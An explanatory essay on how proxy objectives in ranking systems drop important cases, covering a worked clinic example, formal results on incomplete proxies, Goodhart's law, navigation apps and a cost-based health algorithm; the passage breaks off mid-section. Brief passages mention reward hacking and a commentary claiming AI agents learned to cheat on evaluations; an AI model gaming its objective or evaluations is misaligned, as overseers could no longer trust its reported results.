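# Optimisation objectives as filters: how proxy measures in AI systems leave out the cases that matter most

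## What an optimisation objective is and how it leaves cases out

Many computer systems work by ranking. Hospitals use them to rank patients for extra care, and map services use them to rank routes. Every such ranking needs an objective, which is the quantity that designers build the system to maximise or minimise, such as minutes on the road or the share of correct diagnoses. People choose this quantity for the system. The Philippine Star's *AI can learn a lesson from Hume and Kant* gives the example of a navigation program, which finds the quickest route to a destination that a person has set.

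The true goal of a system is what the people who use it, or whose lives it affects, want it to achieve. A hospital, for example, wants healthier patients. Designers replace the true goal with a proxy, a measurable quantity that they expect to change with the goal, usually because the goal itself is hard to measure. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives the examples of step counts for health, test scores for education and citation counts for good research.

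In machine learning, the proxy often enters through the training data. A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them until the formula's output comes close to a recorded outcome, called the label, across many past cases. If the label is last year's medical bill, the model predicts medical bills, even if its makers market the result as a "risk score".

### Scores, places and dropped cases

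Many of these systems score every case, sort the cases by score and serve the top k, where k is the number of places available. The cut-off is the score a case needs to receive attention, care or an answer. Managers may set the cut-off in advance, at 80 points for instance, and then the number of people served varies. If they set the number of places instead, the cut-off is the score of the lowest-ranked case served. A person whose condition has not changed can then lose a place because other people scored higher that week.

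An objective acts as a filter that lets some cases through and leaves others out. A dropped case is a person or situation that is highly important under the true goal but ends up outside the top k. How important a case must be to count as "highly important" is a judgement. A dropped case is not necessarily anyone's fault, because with forty urgent patients and ten places, any objective will drop at least thirty of them.

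Only the order of the scores around the cut-off decides who gets in, so a proxy can follow the true goal fairly well across all cases and still misrank the cases near the cut-off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between proxy and target does not establish that the policy which maximises the proxy also maximises the target.

### Six patients and two places

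In this invented example, a clinic has two places in a programme of intensive care at home and six patients who could use them. For each patient the clinic has a severity rating, a forecast of next year's medical spending, a forecast of how many healthy months the programme would add, and a margin of error on that last forecast.

| Patient | Severity (0–10) | Expected spending ($ thousand) | Expected gain from care (healthy months) | Uncertainty of the gain (± months) |
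|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 15 | 10 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| F | 8 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

Patient F is seriously ill but lives far from any hospital and has seen a doctor twice in three years. With so few visits, the patient's bills are small, and there is so little on record that the forecast of the patient's gain has a very wide range.

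Suppose the clinic's true goal is to help people who are both very ill and likely to benefit, and that severity multiplied by expected gain measures this well enough. F scores highest with 64, followed by D with 40, C with 30, B and E with 27 each, and A with 20. The right pair is therefore F and D, with a combined score of 104. But the clinic has not written this goal down, and it ranks people by one of four simpler objectives, each easy to justify.

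| Objective | Pair served | F's rank | Value of the pair under the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest severity | A and B | 3rd | 47 |
| Highest expected spending | B and C | 5th | 57 |
| Highest expected gain | D and E | 3rd | 67 |
| Highest gain after subtracting the uncertainty | D and C | 6th | 70 |

Each objective picks a different pair of patients, and none of the pairs includes F. F is near the top on both things the clinic cares about but leads on neither, so ranking by either one alone puts two people ahead of F. The other two objectives rank F even lower, one because F costs little and the other because F is hard to predict. Expected gain is a reasonable proxy by the usual test, since it correlates with the true value at about 0.54 across the six patients, but it still misses the most important case.

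A manager who compared the four objectives by total good would choose gain minus uncertainty, with a total of 70, but it is also the only one that ranks F last. The total can therefore improve while a particular dropped case falls further down the ranking.

### How an objective comes to drop a case

The simplest way an objective leaves cases out is by omitting a quantity people value. Ranking by severity doesn't account for how much each person would gain, so A receives a place that adds two months.

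A proxy can also be present and broadly sensible but mean different things for different people. A forecast bill of $12,000 suggests mild illness in someone who lives beside a hospital, but F, with the same forecast, is severely ill and lives a long drive away. This error is called label bias. It arises when the label relates to the true goal differently in different groups, as when a care-management algorithm uses health spending to measure need.

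Average accuracy counts every case equally, so rare cases have little effect on it. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 blood samples, ten of which carry a rare disease. A model that misses all ten and gets every other sample right is 99% accurate. If the model also made twenty trivial errors on the other samples, an engineer would raise its accuracy more by correcting those than by catching the ten, even if nobody in the laboratory had decided that the rare disease does not matter.

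An objective can also leave cases out through its horizon, the length of future time over which it counts benefits. A planner with a five-year horizon counts the same benefit from a flood wall that will stand for five years as from one that will stand for fifty, and picks the shorter-lived wall if it is slightly cheaper. The planner gives no weight to the people the longer-lived wall would protect after year five.

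Finally, some objectives penalise cases that are hard to predict. This caution can be reasonable, since a clinic may prefer a fairly certain gain of four months to a very doubtful gain of eight. But uncertainty often comes from thin records, which result from few visits, so the penalty can fall on the people the clinic already sees least.

### A formal result about what the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the first of these routes mathematically. It describes the state of the world by a list of L numbers, called attributes. People value every attribute, so their utility (the number that expresses how good a state is) rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if its cost, given by a function that also rises with every attribute,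 stays within a limit. The designer gives a machine a proxy utility that contains only some of the attributes, and the machine changes the world step by step until it reaches the highest feasible value of that proxy.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in that state. The machine could lower it a little, which would free some resources without changing the proxy, and use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final. The proof doesn't assume that the machine is malicious or makes errors.

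Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further unit of either attribute uses more of the resource than the one before. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If nobody can measure beauty and the machine maximises x alone, it ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of about 4.25.

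The machine starts with happiness (x) and beauty (y) both at 3, for a total of 6, and some resources unused. It wastes nothing, so it first uses the spare resources to raise x to about 3.58. This brings the total to 6.58, so at first pursuing the proxy also improves the total. After that, every gain in happiness requires a loss of beauty. At x = 4, only 2 units of beauty remain and the total is back at 6. Gaining the last quarter of a unit of happiness means giving up both of those units.

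Neth points out that an attribute may stand for one person's well-being. The theorem then implies that someone whose well-being is left out of the objective, and who draws on the same resources as people whose well-being is included, ends up with the lowest well-being that the constraints allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the first theorem is unsurprising and that the final state may not even be a poor one. Their second theorem, which concerns harm, applies when, for any given level of utility, the states that are feasible (leaving the floors aside) and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. Under that condition, and only under it, maximising any such incomplete proxy brings true utility below any chosen level, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low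 enough.

Much depends on that proviso. In the example the floor is zero, and if the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, with a total of 4, maximising happiness alone leaves people slightly better off, at 4.25. Neth's first objection is that the theorem shows proxies would be ruinous if the floors were low, but often they are not. His second is that compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit, so the theorem does not cover worlds where things can only get so bad, although proxies plainly fail in those worlds too. The results also describe only the end of the process, not how fast a machine gets there, and a machine that stops early or has weak control over the world may never reach it.

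The proof applies only if the omitted attribute uses up a shared resource. If it uses none, lowering it frees nothing that could help the machine increase the proxy. Omission is also sometimes harmless because the true goal would have given the attribute no resources anyway. In Neth's example, true utility is x + 2y under the limit x + y ≤ 5. A proxy that contains only y reaches the best possible state, since each unit of resource adds twice as much utility when it goes to y.

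Neth proposes replacing compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave things worse than they are now. The state with 3 of each attribute meets the condition and the state with 2 of each does not, which matches the two outcomes above. This version seems more useful for real systems, because a hospital or a city can ask whether completely neglecting a particular group of people would make things worse than they are now, whatever the others gained.

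Including every attribute in a proxy does not remove the danger. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that do this but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. In their example, a restaurant's AI agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but some proxies that increase with both are still maximised by completely sacrificing satisfaction for volume. The paper proves that such proxies exist but does not estimate how often training would produce one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most reported examples of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and that designers can typically repair the objective. They consider it unclear whether Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scenario is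 easy to avoid.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies within their model. If the machine holds all omitted attributes constant, every gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. If people keep revising the proxy as conditions change, they can make a series of changes that are each an improvement. Neth replies that both remedies require people to monitor attributes that they left out of the proxy because they could not measure them.

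### Goodhart's law and its neighbours

This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In his wording, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, an observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. The more familiar version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated Goodhart's remark, Marilyn Strathern popularised it, and attempts to formalise it mathematically are recent.

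The strength of the effect described by Goodhart's law depends on the errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the effect is very weak. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. This is a problem for any rule that serves the top k, because it uses only the highest scores.

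A proxy measure can fail even when nobody games it, although people often take Goodhart's law to be about cheating. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and only the adversarial one involves gaming the proxy, according to the summary in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). To use an example from *Embedded Agency*, a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets a worse team than one who watches them play. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may come to reward length, and selecting answers by that score then yields longer answers that are no better.

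Gaming differs from two other faults because it requires a person or system that responds to the measure. For example, call-centre agents whose employer rewards short calls start to cut customers off. A 2026 commentary in Social Europe interprets recent AI agents in a similar way, saying that their training rewards user approval and task completion and that they have learned to cheat on evaluations. This is an interpretation, and the commentary reports no experiment. In the clinic, gaming would begin if doctors learned that severity was the deciding factor and started to record every patient as a 9.

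A wrong objective gives wrong results from the first day, before anyone has had time to respond to it. Ranking by spending puts F fifth even though every figure is honest, and a perfect audit of F's bills would only confirm the $12,000. Missing data is a different problem, one that more information can solve. Suppose the clinic wants the largest gain and ranks by it. The objective is right, but F's forecast is 8 months with a margin of 8. A thorough examination might show a gain of 12, which would put F first, or a gain of 3, in which case the clinic was right to pass F over.

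The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since designers often adopt a wrong objective because they lack data on the right one. Still, the two problems need different remedies, and the literature sometimes groups them together. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses, under the heading "proxy gaming", both the residents of Hanoi who cut the tails off live rats to collect a bounty and the use of healthcare costs as a sign of health risk. The residents were gaming the bounty, but the cost measure fails even if no patient or hospital manipulates anything, so stricter policing would not fix it.

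Scarcity is a separate reason people are left out. Even if the clinic ranked by its true goal, A, B, C and E would go without, and B, with a severity of 9, could fairly complain of serious need. If the true goal were total healthy months, D and E would be the correct pair, and F would lose eight months because there is no third place. A person's exclusion is therefore not evidence against the objective by itself. The evidence against it is that a less important case took a place a more important one needed, and showing this requires stating the true goal and comparing the people who got places with those who didn't. A rough check is to count how many places there would have to be before a given person got one. F would need three places if the clinic ranked by severity or expected gain, and five if it ranked by spending. If it ranked by gain minus uncertainty, F would get in only when there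 was room for everyone.

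## Route planning: the fastest, the most predictable and the cheapest route

A route planner also ranks its options, but it usually recommends one route between two points, the best it finds, and perhaps shows one or two alternatives. A small change in the objective can therefore change the recommendation completely.

The usual method is shortest-path search. The planner stores the map as a network of junctions joined by stretches of road, and gives each stretch a weight, such as its average driving time in minutes. It then looks for the route whose weights add up to the smallest total. Dijkstra's algorithm, the textbook version, does this without trying every route. It works outwards from the start, always dealing next with the remaining junction that has the smallest total weight so far. Suppose the direct road from home to a bridge takes 7 minutes, but the school is 4 minutes from home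 and the bridge is 2 minutes from the school. The program fixes the school at 4 minutes, finds that the bridge is 6 minutes away via the school, and replaces the 7 with a 6. Once it has dealt with every junction less than 6 minutes away, it can't find a faster route to the bridge, because no stretch of road has a negative weight.

If an engineer replaces the minutes assigned to each road with dollars, the same procedure finds the cheapest route just as correctly. Anything not counted in those minutes or dollars, such as a school crossing or a burning hillside, has no effect on the route.

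### Two routes, three minutes apart

An average travel time can hide a lot of day-to-day variation. *A New Formulation of The Shortest Path Problem with On-Time Arrival Reliability* (Andonov and Yang, 2018) illustrates this with two routes to the same destination. Route 1 takes 40 minutes with probability 0.5, 50 minutes with probability 0.2, 60 minutes with probability 0.2 and 70 minutes with probability 0.1. Route 2 takes 50 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 minutes with probability 0.2.

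The mean journey time for Route 1 is 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 70 = 49 minutes. The spread in the table below is the standard deviation, which measures how far a typical journey is from the mean. On-time probability is the chance that a journey ends within a time budget. For a budget of 60 minutes, it is the total probability of all outcomes up to 60 minutes.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
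|---|---|---|
| Mean (minutes) | 49 | 52 |
| Spread (minutes) | 10.4 | 4 |
| On-time probability, 60-minute budget | 90% | 100% |
| On-time probability, 45-minute budget | 50% | 0% |

A planner that minimises mean travel time sends everybody along Route 1. Andonov and Yang point out that this is a mistake for someone who has 60 minutes to catch a flight. That traveller misses the plane one time in ten on Route 1 and never misses it on Route 2.

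An engineer might make the planner favour steady routes, for instance by adding some multiple of the spread to the mean. Route 2 ranks first if the multiple is above about 0.47. With a multiple of one half, Route 1 scores 54.2 and Route 2 scores 54.0. This ranking suits the air traveller, but not a parent who has 45 minutes to reach a nursery before it closes. The planner prefers Route 2, which always gets the parent there late, even though Route 1 would arrive in time on half of trips.

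A driver with at least 40 but less than 50 minutes is more likely to arrive on time by Route 1, and one with at least 50 but less than 70 minutes is more likely to do so by Route 2. With less than 40 minutes, neither route gets the driver there on time, and with 70 or more, both do. No fixed ranking of the two routes can serve both the parent and the air traveller, so the planner needs a deadline from each driver. In Andonov and Yang's version of the problem, the deadline is an input and the goal is to find the route most likely to meet it.

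That objective also ignores how late the driver is, so two minutes late counts the same as twenty-two. If the driver has 48 minutes, Route 1 is on time half the time and Route 2 never is, so Route 1 scores much higher. Route 1 is the right choice if the driver has to catch a ferry that leaves at minute 48. It is probably the wrong choice for a dinner with friends, because the driver would be 5 minutes late on average, compared with 4 on Route 2, which also carries no risk of being 22 minutes late.

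The probability of arriving on time is harder to compute than the mean travel time. Mean times add up along a route, so the best way to reach the bridge is the same whatever comes after it. With a deadline, the choice between a steady road to the bridge and a variable one depends on how long the rest of the journey will take. Andonov and Yang's program therefore keeps several partial routes. For each one, it calculates the chance of arriving on time if the rest of the journey took the shortest possible time, and it extends the partial route with the highest chance. It discards a partial route when another route to the same junction is at least as likely to get there within any given time, and it stops when no unfinished route could beat the best finished one.

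The forecasts can also mislead people with deadlines. Engineers often record travel times for each stretch of road and treat the stretches as independent, although a jam on one tends to come with a jam on the next. In Andonov and Yang's example, 100 cars drove two successive stretches; 80 of them took 14 minutes and 20 took 20 minutes. Another 100 cars drove only the first stretch, without delay. The first stretch was therefore slow on 10% of trips and the second on 20%, and multiplying the two gives a 2% chance of a 20-minute journey. (The paper gives 3%, apparently from slightly different inputs.) In fact, 20% of the cars that drove both stretches took that long. A driver with 18 minutes to spare would see a 98% chance of arriving on time, but only 80% of the full trips were fast enough.

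Andonov and Yang solve this by storing travel times for whole sequences of roads, but this requires enough cars to have driven the sequence. On less popular routes the planner has to fall back on separate records for each road, which can make a route look steadier than it is. Sparse records had the opposite effect for patient F in the clinic, where they made the forecast look less certain.

### Adding fuel and tolls

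Suppose that Route 1 costs $9 in fuel and tolls and Route 2 costs $6. Add an invented Route 3, a back road that costs $3 and takes either 60 or 70 minutes with equal probability, so its mean is 65 minutes and its spread is 5 minutes. Route 1 is then the fastest on average, Route 2 the most predictable and Route 3 the cheapest. The air traveller would miss half of all flights by taking Route 3.

A planner can combine time and money by putting a price on an hour of driving. Route 3 has the lowest combined cost if that price is below about $14, Route 2 if it is between $14 and $60, and Route 1 if it is above $60. The driver may never see the price that determines the route.

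If a company sets this price at $20 an hour for everyone, everyone gets Route 2. A driver who is short of money and has a free afternoon pays $3 more than necessary, and the parent arrives at a closed nursery. Setting a separate price for each person would not fully solve this, because the same parent might value an hour at $10 on a Sunday and far more at twenty to six on a weekday. It seems better to show all three routes with their average time, worst time and price, and let the driver choose.

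Offering a choice of routes works when the driver knows what is at stake and bears the consequences. In the cases below, at least one of these conditions fails.

### The Skirball fire

In December 2017 the Skirball wildfire closed the 405 freeway in the Sepulveda Pass in Los Angeles. According to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017), officials said that navigation apps had sent some drivers trying to avoid the fire into burning neighbourhoods under evacuation orders. The police told people not to rely on apps such as Google Maps and Waze to get out of a fire zone.

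Roads that people have fled are empty and therefore fast. LAist suggested that the algorithm may have favoured some roads in the path of the flames for this reason, as nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone. The reporters raised this as a possibility and gave no count of the drivers affected.

Routing during the fire might have failed because of missing data or a wrong objective, and there is good evidence for missing data. The city's transportation department told LAist that a road closure went through several checks, starting with officers in the field, before it reached Waze. The department did not work with Google Maps, although that app took some alerts from Waze, which Google also owned. If the closures had arrived immediately, a planner that minimised time would have avoided those roads without any change to its objective.

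The traffic data may well have been right. The roads were empty, and better data would only have confirmed that. But a road can be dangerous before anybody closes it, for example when the fire is half a mile away and the wind is changing. A planner that minimises only travel time would still send drivers down that road, even with a perfect live map of the flames. Waze let its users report dangers, but LAist noted that the app did not always change the route in response. Some caution is sensible, since a few false reports could close a street, but it also means that the app could receive a warning without changing anyone's route.

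Late data is probably the better explanation of what went wrong that week, because a recorded closure would have kept drivers out. The objective explains why the missing data was so dangerous. The planner treated a road with no recorded closure as safe, and was more likely to choose it because it was empty, although the lack of traffic might have alarmed a local driver.

Waze and Google did not immediately reply to LAist. A few months later, a Google spokesperson defended the company's routing in general terms in Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), an article about traffic, not fires. Without mentioning danger, the spokesperson said that the algorithm considered a number of factors, including historical data, and that Google was constantly working to improve it.

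One possible fix is an evacuation-zone rule, under which the planner rejects any through route that enters a declared zone, however long the alternative is. If the road through the zone takes 12 minutes and the way around takes 40, the rule adds 28 minutes to each driver's trip. A planner could instead add a time penalty for danger, but the penalty would have to exceed 28 minutes to change this route. Unlike the ban, a penalty large enough for this route might be too small on another evening, when the way around could take two hours.

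The ban needs exceptions, though. People inside the zone have to use its roads to get out. Someone outside may be going in to fetch a parent who doesn't drive, and without directions that person would have to guess the route. The ban also depends on knowing the zone's boundaries, which nobody had passed on in 2017.

### The people who live along the route

For years before the fire, residents near the Sepulveda Pass had complained that Waze sent heavy traffic through their narrow canyon roads, which slowed emergency vehicles even on ordinary days, LAist reported. City councilman Paul Krekorian asked Waze to remove some of the smaller streets from its routing, without success. Waze was known for prioritizing short trips over keeping drivers on main roads.

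The driver's objective contains no term for the people who live on a side street. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute omitted from the objective is at risk when it competes for a resource with an included one. Here, quiet for residents and speed for drivers compete for the same road space. Traffic on the side street usually stops increasing before the worst case, because the street slows as it fills and the planner stops sending extra cars once it is as slow as the main road. The residents are therefore protected only by congestion outside their homes.

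Residents cannot change a navigation app's objective, but they may be able to change the travel times it uses. *POTs* (2018), short for "protective optimization technologies", models this for Leonia, New Jersey, and Lieusaint, France. The model searches for the set of streets where slower driving would do most to keep through traffic out. It allows the travel time on each street to rise by up to 75%, which a town might achieve with lower speed limits or speed bumps. In Leonia, the best solution keeps drivers out as long as highway traffic moves faster than 26 miles per hour. In Lieusaint, Waze starts sending drivers through the town when highway traffic slows to 16 miles per hour, and the intervention lowers that threshold to 10.

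Residents also use these streets, so the protection slows their own journeys too, and the paper finds that larger slowdowns affect the town much more. *POTs* acknowledges that planners would probably send the cars somewhere else, which would move the harm to another town. If every town along a highway did this, the routes would compare with each other roughly as they did before, but everybody's streets would be slower.

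Planning routes around a different driver preference does not necessarily help the people who live along the route. A scenic route, for example, is pleasant only for the driver. *Beautiful…but at What Cost?* (Johnson, Henderson and colleagues, 2017) examines the side effects of choosing routes for beauty, safety or simplicity.

### Drivers in each other's way

Drivers can also be worse off because each route planner optimises only for its own user. For example, 1,000 drivers might have to choose between a highway, which takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and another road, which always takes 20 minutes. If each driver takes the faster road, all of them end up on the highway, which then takes 20 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching.

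If 20 of the 1,000 drivers, or 2%, move to the other road, their journey still takes 20 minutes. The highway now takes 19.8 minutes, so the remaining 980 drivers save 12 seconds each, or 196 minutes in total. The best arrangement puts 500 cars on each road and reduces the average journey to 17.5 minutes. A planner that serves each driver separately will never settle on this arrangement, because any driver on the slower road could save about five minutes by switching back.

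How much real navigation apps cause this sort of crowding depends on how many people use them. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) simulates traffic in three cities, keeping the number of vehicles fixed and varying the share, chosen at random, that follows an app's recommendations. At high rates of adoption, the vehicles used a much narrower range of roads in every city and with every navigation service tested. Congestion and emissions became more concentrated on those roads.

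*Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) reports a more favourable result. In its simulation, traffic improved when between 30% and 60% of drivers followed routes that adjusted to current conditions. The study also used a model from epidemiology to describe how congestion spreads between roads and later clears. Congestion spread least, relative to how fast it cleared, when 40% of drivers used such routes. Both studies can be right, because drivers with good information relieve the busiest roads until too many of them have the same information and crowd the alternatives.

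A city's layout also affects how far traffic can spread over different routes. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) proposes a measure of this called DiverCity. In its simulations, well-chosen changes to speed limits on the roads that attract the most traffic could spread the routes out while keeping journeys efficient. This is similar to the Leonia intervention, except that a planner would consider the whole city when making the changes.

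Google defends ordinary routing on the grounds that it saves time. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a detailed traffic simulation of Salt Lake City to estimate the effect of the app's live navigation. In the simulation, users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Users for whom the app found a different route from their original one saved an average of 12.5% and 3.4%. If the other users saved nothing, both pairs of figures suggest that about half the users received a different route.

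The study used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic, and Arora and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, expected larger savings as congestion returned. That is plausible, because drivers would have more jams to avoid, but the 2024 simulations suggest that the detours would also become more crowded. The headline figures are averages over users, so they leave out residents of the alternative streets, who could suffer a serious nuisance even if users save a lot.

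### Google's ten-city experiment

Researchers have long proposed that apps should deliberately spread drivers across different routes. The Register (2016) described a study of several cities, including Lisbon, Porto and the San Francisco Bay Area, which estimated that congestion could fall by as much as 30% if a small number of drivers accepted slightly less convenient routes. Two years later Alexandre Bayen, a traffic researcher at Berkeley, made a similar suggestion in Route Fifty, which noted that it would require rival companies to work together. If only one app sent its users on slower routes, they would have a reason to switch to a competitor.

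Google later tried it alone. *Nature Cities* published the results in 2026 as "Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions", and *The power of collaboration*, by two of the engineers involved (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), describes the experiments. In each of ten large American cities, the team selected about 100 stretches of road with regular bottlenecks or heavy traffic at peak hours. It then modified Google Maps to add a penalty, on top of real travel time, to routes through these stretches. The penalty was enough to put another route first if that route had a similar travel time and used similar types of road.

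The experiment ran for six months and used a switchback design, in which the whole city alternated between the modified algorithm and the normal one on consecutive days. Rerouting some drivers at random and comparing them with the others on the same day would have been a poor measure of the effect on the city, because if the experiment cleared a highway, the drivers in the comparison group would have benefited too.

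The experiment changed the recommended route for under 2% of the trips that Google observed. On the selected stretches, speeds rose by a median of about 2%, and fuel consumption fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across a much larger set of roads, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times of the morning and afternoon. In Atlanta, Arora and Kreidieh show that traffic moved from a central highway to many roads around the edge of the region, each taking a small share.

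The second set of figures matters more than the first, because diverting cars from one road can slow other roads by more than it speeds up that one. Google's figures show no such net slowdown, although the researchers describe the results for the wider set as more diffuse.

The effects varied between cities. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), quoting SFGate, gives a gain of about 4.6% in Los Angeles, where the experiment targeted highways. Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning at UCLA who was not involved, told SFGate that the study was a good illustration of an old idea, and that diverting a few cars from a road close to its limit has a "not gigantic but noticeable result". The gain is far below the 30% in the 2016 estimate. The two figures measure different things, and Google deliberately kept its intervention small, but the comparison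 still gives reason to doubt that routing alone can solve congestion.

Bayen, a co-author of the experiment, explained the small scale by induced demand, the tendency of better roads to attract more driving. If the improvement is large enough to notice, some people start driving more and the benefit disappears. An objective that treats the number of cars as fixed would leave this out. Ricardo Olea, a traffic engineer in San Francisco, goes further in unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), saying that the real way to reduce delay and pollution is to have fewer vehicles on the road.

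### What the rerouted drivers paid

Google's post says only that the alternative routes had similar travel times. Press accounts put the average delay at about 30 seconds per rerouted trip. This figure appears on unwire.hk and in RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative American site.

The gain to everyone else was much smaller per person. RedState puts the average saving at 0.25% of a trip, and SFGate reports that travel times fell by 0.7%. On a 20-minute journey, these are about 3 and 8 seconds. If the experiment reroutes one in 50 such trips, that driver loses 30 seconds and the other 49 together gain roughly two and a half to seven minutes, so the exchange is clearly worthwhile when judged by total travel time.

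But the delays may fall repeatedly on the same people. On every treatment day, the experiment penalised the same 100 or so stretches, so a commuter whose normal route crossed one of them could have received the slower route on about 65 mornings in six months. At 30 seconds each, the delays would total roughly half an hour, which few people would notice. An average of 30 seconds could also include some detours that added several minutes, and even one of those could matter to the parent with 45 minutes to reach the nursery.

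The sharpest objection, made by RedState, is about consent: Google treated people's commutes as a resource to redistribute and told none of the drivers whether the modified algorithm was in use on a given day. According to Slashdot, Google declined to tell SFGate whether it had informed the drivers or the city authorities. RedState also objects that outsiders cannot check the results, because Google treats the trip data as confidential. The company released its statistical code, and *Nature Cities* had the paper peer reviewed, but independent researchers still cannot rerun the analysis on the original trips.

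There are reasonable replies to the objection about consent. According to unwire.hk, the researchers emphasise that drivers could still ignore the suggested route or use another app. Companies also change their routing algorithms regularly without asking anyone. Ordinary routing burdens people who never agreed to it, including the residents of the canyon roads, and it is hard to see why taking 30 seconds of a driver's time should need consent when sending traffic past someone's house for a year does not.

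The freedom to refuse a detour means little, though, if drivers don't know they are being given one. People who open a navigation app generally assume that the first route is the best one for them. The app could show a note under the route saying that it takes about 30 seconds longer and relieves the highway, and offer the faster route one tap away. Some drivers would decline the detour, which would weaken its effect by an unknown amount. Bayen's concern about induced demand doesn't justify omitting the note, because he worried that people would notice better traffic and drive more, not that they would learn about a detour.

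Induced demand makes the ethical problem worse in one respect. Kristjan Port, a technology commentator for Estonian public radio, observes in *Google'i eksperiment kasvatas suurlinnades liikluskiirust paar protsenti* that if a larger and more lasting improvement attracts new cars until the benefit is gone, the drivers who took the long way really have been made fools of. They would still be taking longer routes, with no benefit to anyone. A company that wanted to make such routing permanent would therefore have to keep checking that the benefit still existed.

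Google's experiment replaced the individual driver's time with something closer to the total time of all drivers, and on the available figures most drivers gained. This objective still leaves out the people who live along the roads. Preferring alternative routes on similar types of road probably kept most diverted highway traffic off residential streets, but Arora and Kreidieh report only speed, fuel consumption and emissions. A street that carries more cars counts as a success by these measures if they move freely, even if the street has become harder for a child to cross.

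Google's other traffic project, Project Green Light, makes it easier to apply local knowledge. Google suggests new timings for traffic lights, and city engineers decide whether to use them. RedState reports that engineers in Manchester ignored most of the suggestions, that Seattle reversed at least one, and that the system lacked information about things such as bus routes and a nearby school. The account is second-hand and unfriendly to Google, but the arrangement it describes is useful because someone who knows the street can reject a recommendation before it affects anybody, whereas navigation apps send recommendations straight to drivers.

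California plans to measure some of what the apps leave out. On 14 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2015, which requires the state transportation department, Caltrans, to carry out a pilot study in one area and report by 1 January 2029. El Comercio's *California pone en la mira a Google Maps, Waze y otras apps* (2026) explains that the law bans nothing and does not require companies to change their routes. That account is more detailed than Streetsblog California's *Legislative Update* (2026), which describes the law as a way of stopping apps from sending through traffic onto neighbourhood streets. Caltrans must study how much traffic the apps move from highways to local roads and how this affects road surfaces and crashes. It must also study whether the diverted traffic delays police, fire crews and ambulances, as residents near the Sepulveda Pass said it did before the Skirball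 fire.

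## Health spending used as a measure of medical need

In the United States, hospitals and insurers use ranked lists of patients to fill "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and better-coordinated treatment. The help is expensive, so only a small share of patients can receive it. Unlike a driver who can ignore a suggested route, a patient usually cannot reject a low position on the list and may not know that the list exists.

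*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the commercial algorithms that choose these patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Companies keep the details secret, so outsiders can rarely study one properly, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records.

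The true goal is to give the places to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because it means comparing how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. That assumption can be wrong, as it was for patient A in the clinic example, who was the most severely ill and gained the least. The developers then made a second substitution by using next year's medical spending as the measure of need.

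### From insurance claims to a place in the programme

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, to forecast the patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked them to consider the programme.

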